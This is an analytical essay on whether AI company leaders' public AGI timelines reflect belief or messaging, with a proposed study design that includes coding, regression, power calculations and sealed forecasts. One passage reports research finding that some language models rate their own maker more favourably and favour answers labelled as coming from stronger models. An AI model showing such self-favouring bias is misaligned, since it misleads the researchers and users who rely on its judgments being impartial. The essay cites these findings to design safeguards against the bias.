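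Anthropic's founders have also each pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropy. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts the total at about $79 billion at the company's last private share price. If they keep the pledge, they will gain only a fifth as much from any rise in the shares, which weakens the theory that they exaggerate to get rich. But the remaining fifth would still average nearly $3 billion each, and founders who want to give money away still have a reason to want a higher share price.

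The pledge is revocable, and the filing leaves the timing of the donations open. A founder could also give away 98 per cent of his shares and still help control the company. None of this depends on when AGI arrives, so the pledge can't show what date the founders expect. The timing of their gifts might show this, because someone who expects powerful AI in a year or two and wants to fund safety research or help displaced workers has a strong reason to give soon.

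### Researchers who walked away

Some departing employees have been willing to give up a much larger share of their wealth than their chief executives have. Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his vested shares. He has said they made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After a public outcry that May, OpenAI said it would not take vested shares from former employees, but he had already made his choice.

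This is strong evidence that Kokotajlo meant what he said about the dangers of AI, but weaker evidence about his timeline. At the time he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at about 50 per cent, but refusing to sign gave him the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which would have been valuable to him even if he had expected AGI in 2035.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the AI industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027 (State of AI, *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*, 2026). NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in stock when it listed (Compton, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight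 millionaires, reports say*, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, but Coxon had joined only that year, so he may have given up far less.

His prediction was also about what could happen in the worst cases, so it isn't a forecast that AGI will probably arrive by 2027. Someone who thinks his employer is gambling with people's lives might resign whether he expects a disaster in two years or ten.

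The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10 per cent. Anthropic was about to ask investors for tens of billions of dollars. State of AI argues that the exchange was unlikely to be a stunt, because no bank preparing an offering would want such a headline. However, Hubinger did not have to give up his job or his shares to say this, so he gave up less than Coxon did.

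These cases show that at least some people at the laboratories hold alarming beliefs about AI even when it costs them money. That makes it more plausible that executives, who work with the same people and see the same results, hold them too. But Kokotajlo and Coxon left because they disagreed with how their companies were acting, so their views are weak evidence of what the people running those companies believe. The thousands of employees who stayed also reveal little about what insiders believe, because a person with $44 million in unsold stock has a good reason to stay whatever she thinks about AGI.

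### The AGI clause

Under its original agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft invested billions of dollars in return for a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the licence did not cover AGI. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI. The exclusion was valuable to OpenAI if AGI came early, because OpenAI could then keep its best technology from its largest investor.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI sooner than the facts justified. The leaked definition protected Microsoft against this by tying AGI to $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, OpenAI could have built a system that matched people at every task and still been years away from AGI.

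The two companies revised their terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft obtained rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

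Extending Microsoft's rights to 2032 would have given away about four years of exclusive control over AGI if OpenAI's leaders expected it in 2028, but nothing if they expected it in 2035. Taken alone, the extension suggests that they privately expected AGI later than Altman's public deadline of January 2029.

But OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure itself into a more conventional company, and it may have thought that was worth the concession. It may also have considered the old exclusion nearly worthless if it had to earn $100 billion before using it. And it kept some terms that benefit it if AGI arrives early, since verification would end both the revenue sharing and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research. The revision is therefore only slight evidence of a longer private timeline.

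Microsoft's side of the bargain is easier to interpret. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Patel in February 2025 that companies claiming to have reached AGI were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Eight months later, Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models after AGI. A company certain that AGI was decades away would have had little reason to bargain for them. But Microsoft didn't need to think AGI was likely before 2032, since even a 10 per cent chance of losing access could easily have justified a concession elsewhere. It may also just have wanted to end the arguments about what AGI means.

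These terms made it possible to test OpenAI's sincerity in a way that interviews can't. Altman risks little by saying that OpenAI will soon have a system he would call AGI, but if the company asked a panel of experts to verify such a system, it would risk being publicly rejected.

### Marcus's million-dollar offers

A bet comes closest to meeting the standard, because a person who bets on a claim loses money if it is false and wins money if it is true. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on Musk's 2024 prediction of AI smarter than any one human, and again on his 2026 prediction about digital work. Musk did not respond to either offer.

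At even odds, anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not should expect to profit from such a bet. Musk may have been less confident than he sounded, but he also had reasons to ignore Marcus even if he believed his own forecast. A million dollars is a hundred-thousandth of a $100 billion fortune, so winning would not have been worth much of his time. Accepting would have given a persistent critic a lot of attention. The two men could also have spent years arguing about whether AI was smarter than any human. And if Musk won, he would collect while AI was transforming the economy, when an extra million dollars might matter even less to him.

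Bets can solve some of these problems. At the end of 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Judges will settle the bet, and the loser will give money to charity, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does. On the money alone, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought his chance of winning was above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, but he may have enjoyed the argument enough to accept worse odds.

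Musk's silence is much weaker evidence than Brundage's acceptance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Musk would ignore an offer like this 90 per cent of the time if he believed his prediction and 98 per cent of the time if he didn't. The Bayes factor in favour of disbelief would be about 1.1 (0.98/0.90). If Musk had accepted, that would not have been strong evidence of belief either, because a million dollars is a low price for the publicity.

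## A test that could separate belief from messaging

Even executives who ignore a bet still have to talk about AI, and much of what they say is on record. Researchers could use those statements to test whether an executive's predicted dates change with the audience. They would have to publish their rules for selecting statements before reading them, since much of the existing evidence consists of claims that people noticed because of their timing.

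### Collecting the statements

The researchers would choose speakers by job title, for example the chief executive and chief scientist of each leading AI company, and set a period such as 2023 to 2026. They would then list every recorded occasion when those people spoke or wrote about AI, including earnings calls, hearings, interviews, blog posts, court exhibits and staff messages that became public.

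The list of appearances should come from event calendars, podcast feeds and official archives. A search for "AGI" would miss interviews in which an executive discussed AI without giving a date, and those interviews are needed to compare how often executives give dates to different audiences. If an executive gave a date at eight of ten investor meetings but only two of ten hearings, the choice to give one would depend on the audience even if the date never changed.

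Occasions with investors, legislators or staff are rare enough that the researchers could include them all. Interviews are far more common, so the researchers could draw a random sample for each speaker in each quarter. Existing collections, such as jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, can't replace a sample because their compilers chose what interested them, but they are useful for checking the new list. If many of their entries were missing from it, the calendars used to build it would have gaps.

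For each statement, coders would record the event, date, probability, audience and prompt, and whether the speaker expected the remark to stay private. Three claims from January 2025, all quoted by Axios, show how this would work:

| Field | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | AI better than people at almost everything | Knowing how to build AGI |
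| Date | "A handful of years": 3 to 7 years | 2 to 3 years | None |
| Probability | "Probably" | "Relatively confident" | "Confident" |
| Audience | Podcast listeners | Wall Street Journal's audience | Anyone online |
| Prompt | Interview | Interview | None |
| Expected privacy | No | No | No |

The range for "a handful" is a judgment, so the researchers should write it into their codebook (the instructions all coders follow) before coding starts.

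The prompt matters because the date can come from the question. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who thinks human-level AI is more likely than not by 2020. If an interviewer asks whether it will exist in 2060, she will say yes, and a careless coder will record 2060 as her forecast.

Expected privacy is the hardest field to code, because it depends on what the speaker believed at the time. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee provides a good precedent. It had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed that staff erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish later ones after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the same members before and after this change and found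 that their meetings became more scripted and less interactive. A coder should therefore classify a remark from 1990 as private even though anyone can read it now. By the same rule, an executive's email to a co-founder counts as private if it became public only through a lawsuit, but a memo to 5,000 employees probably doesn't.

### Coding without knowing the speaker

Two people should independently code the timeline in each statement. They should see the text without the speaker, company or audience, because someone who suspects Musk of exaggerating might read "soon" as one year when he says it and three years when Hassabis does. A third person should use the circumstances to code the audience and how private the speaker expected the statement to be, without seeing the date the speaker gave.

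The researchers can use Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the coders agree. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it equals 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 statements contains a timeline, and they disagree on 10. If about half the statements contain one, the coders would disagree on about 50 by chance, so alpha is 0.8 (1 − 10/50). If only a tenth contain one, they would disagree on about 18 by chance, and alpha falls to about 0.45, even though they still agree on 90. Most statements by AI executives contain no timeline, so the researchers should report the raw agreement as well as alpha.

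A low alpha may also mean that the codebook is unclear. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) themselves coded texts from 14 political science studies, without discussing hard cases. Their alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. When they gave one task clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, its alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Alpha would probably be closer to the high end of that range for a stated year and closer to the low end for expected privacy.

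### Can language models do the coding?

Ten executives may produce thousands of hours of talk, so researchers will want help from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same codebooks they had used. On the tasks where the humans agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. The models disagreed with one another mostly about texts the humans had also disagreed about. But the humans had no training for these tasks, so a practised team might set a higher standard.

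Language models don't code every kind of text reliably. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that models coding descriptions of rituals agreed with one another less than human coders did on all six features tested. An executive's hint about a date may be easier to code than a description of a ritual, but the researchers would have to check this on their own sample.

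Even small labelling errors can lead to a wrong conclusion if they are more common for one audience than another. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses using labels from 18 models and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. Where the human labels showed no effect, some combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one in 94 per cent of cases. The newest models may do better, but someone who tried enough prompts could probably still get a significant result suggesting that executives tailor their timelines, even if they don't. The researchers should therefore register one set of models and one prompt in advance.

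Models may also favour the company that made them, which is a problem for this subject. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) showed models a tweet arguing that language models would not lead to AGI, then asked how likely language models were to lead to AGI at any company. Two Claude models gave higher estimates when the tweet tagged Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable when the story concerned their own company, but those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias.

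Hiding the names from the models that code the statements should reduce bias. When Betley and colleagues asked AI agents to grade answers, the agents favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models. The bias disappeared when the agents had to load only the questions and answers. A vaguer request to be fair worked for Anthropic's agent but not for OpenAI's. A model may still recognise a famous quotation, so no model should code statements by its own maker's executives. *Same question, different history* (2026) similarly did not let models code their own answers.

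Models from several companies could search the transcripts for anything resembling a timeline, and two people could code every passage the models find. The two people should also read a random sample of the rejected passages to estimate how many timelines the models missed. People can code all the dated claims because there are probably only a few hundred.

### The regression

The main analysis would estimate how the stated horizon depends on the audience:

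ln H = α(speaker, month) + δ(event) + β(audience) + γW + ε

H is the stated horizon in years, and ln is the natural logarithm. W is 1 if the speaker made the claim inside an event window, such as the 60 days before a company announced a funding round, and 0 otherwise. The last term, ε, is whatever the other terms don't explain.

Because of the logarithm, the analysis compares timelines by percentage. An executive who tells the public four years and investors three has shortened the timeline by a quarter, as has one who tells the public twenty years and investors fifteen. If the general public is the baseline and β for investors is −0.16, the timelines given to investors are about 15 per cent shorter.

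The speaker-by-month term, α, removes anything that affects all of a speaker's claims in a given month, including natural optimism, an impressive unreleased model and the passage of time. The regression therefore compares Altman's claims only with his other claims from the same month. But a month in which he addressed only one audience doesn't help estimate β.

This term also removes motivated belief, which affects what a speaker tells every audience. The audience comparison therefore tests only for strategic messaging.

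The event term, δ, controls for which event a speaker is predicting. It needs a separate value for each definition of AGI, since Hassabis's AGI is harder to build than the AGI in OpenAI's charter. But an executive could predict an easier event, with a nearer date, when talking to investors, and δ would hide the change. The researchers should also check whether executives predict different events for different audiences.

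The coefficient γ would show whether dates move near funding rounds, which would test Belsunces Gonçalves's assertion that timelines follow funding cycles. However, a 60-day window covers most of two or three months, so the speaker-by-month term would absorb nearly all of its effect. A second regression would give a better estimate of γ if it had a term for each speaker, a term for each month, and outside forecasters as a control group. Hansen and colleagues faced a similar problem because the economy was changing while the Fed became more open, so they compared newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, with experienced ones at the same meetings.

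The 60-day window already looked suspicious in the twelve prominent claims examined earlier, so a fair test can use only claims made after the researchers register the window.

### Claims with no date

Many claims give only a limit. AI Impacts treated "AI will not be here by 2080" as a lower bound, meaning that the speaker thought AI less likely than not by that year. It treated "in about 2045" as both a lower and an upper bound. The researchers could do the same here and enter "a few years" as a range, perhaps two to five years. Interval regression can use such ranges without assigning each claim a single year. The researchers should repeat the analysis with wider ranges to see whether the result changes.

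When a statement gives no date, the researchers should leave the date blank and use a separate regression to estimate whether an executive is more likely to give a date to some audiences than to others. This matters because an executive could tell investors about her timeline only in months when it was short. Whenever she gave a date to both investors and senators, the dates would match, so the main regression would find no gap. The pattern would appear only in which statements lacked a date.

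Coders will still disagree about some statements. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, counting every ambiguous text first one way and then the other. If 50 of 200 statements to investors clearly contain a date, 130 don't and 20 are arguable, the share with a date is between 25 and 35 per cent. If a difference between audiences appears in both calculations, it doesn't depend on how the coders resolved the ambiguous cases.

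Claims that AGI already exists, like Jensen Huang's, need their own category because zero has no logarithm.

### How many matched pairs are enough?

Even a sincere executive will give slightly different dates in two interviews. If the differences in log horizon within matched pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, someone who says five years on one occasion could easily say three or eight on another.

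To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 15 per cent shift at the 5 per cent significance level, the study would need about 100 pairs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / (ln 1.15)² ≈ 100

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. If coding errors raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the study would need about 145 pairs.

| Matched pairs | Smallest shift the study would usually detect | On a four-year horizon |
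|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 27 months |
| 40 | 25% | 12 months |
| 80 | 17% | 8 months |
| 100 | 15% | 7 months |
| 400 | 7% | 3–4 months |

The public record probably contains fewer than 100 pairs of statements in which an executive predicts the same event to different audiences less than about a month apart. The twelve statements compared earlier include only two such pairs, the biological forecast Amodei gave to senators and to podcast listeners, and the AGI deadline Altman gave to Trump and to Bloomberg.

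A systematic search would find more pairs. If ten executives had each produced one usable pair a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, there would now be about 40. At two a year, which seems generous, there would be about 80. But pairs from the same speaker tend to resemble one another. With eight pairs per speaker and a modest correlation of 0.1 between pairs from the same speaker, those 80 would provide only as much information as about 47 independent pairs.

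The study could therefore detect an executive who tells investors three years and senators six, but it would probably miss one who shifts a date by a few months. More public statements would be of limited help, since a strategic executive may keep them consistent.

### Forecasts that executives can't use as advertising

Private forecasts would be far more useful. Each quarter, an executive could write down the probability that a defined event will happen by each of several dates and leave the sealed forecast with a university or an auditor, who would open it after five years. Researchers could then compare it with what the executive said in public the month it was written. Executives might still write sealed forecasts with future readers in mind. The Fed's members began to speak differently even though they knew that nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years.

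An outside body could also ask executives for confidential forecasts and reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score when they report what they believe. A common example is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an executive privately thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028. If she reports 30 per cent, her expected score is

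0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

If she reports 60 per cent, as she might to investors, it is

0.3 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.30.

Exaggerating worsens the executive's expected score by 0.09 points. Even if each point cost her $1 million, she would lose only $90,000, which means little to a billionaire. Confidentiality would therefore matter more than the payment, because it removes most of what she could gain by exaggerating.

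The outside body should also avoid publishing a ranking. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, show that forecasters who want to seem well informed have a reason to stay close to the consensus, while those competing to be the best have a reason to exaggerate their differences from it. In their model, forecasts are honest only when these two pressures exactly cancel. Anonymity may not be enough to make forecasts honest either. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of economic forecasters doesn't publish who made which forecast, yet *Biased surveys* estimates that the forecasters' honest beliefs differ from one another by 30 to 100 per cent less than the forecasts they submit.

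A single AGI forecast can't show whether 30 per cent was a good estimate, because the event either happens or it doesn't. So the outside body should also ask many questions that it can settle within a year, such as questions about test scores or how long an AI agent can work unaided. If executives consistently gave high probabilities to events that didn't happen, that would show optimism but not its cause. Optimists may simply be more likely to join AI companies, a point Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University made to Fortune.

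To detect motivated belief, researchers would need private forecasts made before and after the incentive appeared. Executives could submit one every month, starting before their company had set a date for its next funding round. If the dates they privately predicted moved closer as the round approached, the incentive might be influencing what they believe. But good technical results could have prompted both the round and the new forecasts.

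Anthropic has said it will accept outside evaluators inside the company. If they held no shares, they would make a good control group, because they could see the same unreleased models as the executives but wouldn't have to persuade investors. If executives' private forecasts moved to earlier dates before a funding round and the evaluators' forecasts didn't, motivated belief would be the most likely explanation.

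A company could go further and run an experiment like the one in Munich. It could choose at random which of several senior employees would present its plans to investors, tell them all who was chosen, and record everyone's confidential forecasts before the presenters began preparing. Any difference between the forecasts of those chosen and those not chosen would be due to the assignment or to chance. This would be easier to do with employees than with chief executives, who have to talk to investors anyway.

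Board papers released in litigation could reveal strategic messaging, for example if they forecast 2035 while the chief executive was telling the public 2028. They are much less useful for detecting motivated belief, because it would shape the board papers too. Managers also write board papers to win approval for their plans, so a match with public claims may only show that the board was another audience to persuade.

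Every new forecast would require an executive's cooperation. A sealed forecast that contradicted public statements could become evidence in a shareholder lawsuit, so a lawyer might advise even a sincere executive to refuse. The executives who agreed to take part would probably be more candid than average.

### Results that would count against each hypothesis

Before coding begins, people who haven't seen the statements should write down whether each audience would reward nearer or later dates from each executive. They might predict that investors in a company raising money reward nearer dates. The researchers should also choose the smallest gap that matters. A reasonable choice is 15 per cent, which is about seven months on a four-year horizon.

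| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it | Result that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Public dates differ from private ones in the predicted direction by more than chance explains | Executives give earlier dates than outsiders |
| Strategic messaging | Any gap between private and public dates is clearly smaller than 15% | Two public interviews give the same date |
| Motivated belief | Before funding rounds, executives' private dates move with the evaluators' dates to within 15% | Private dates match public ones |

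"Clearly smaller" means that the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies within 15 per cent of zero. With fewer than about 50 pairs, the interval would be too wide to meet this standard even if the measured gap were zero, so a small study that found no gap would not be evidence against strategic messaging.

More than one hypothesis could fail, and the answer could differ between executives. If an executive's private date moved closer before a funding round and her public date moved even closer, that would suggest she was both convincing herself and exaggerating to others. If public dates differed from private ones in the opposite direction to the prediction, that would count against both sincere belief and the registered version of strategic messaging. Defenders of strategic messaging could propose a new account of what each audience rewards, but they would have to test it on new statements.
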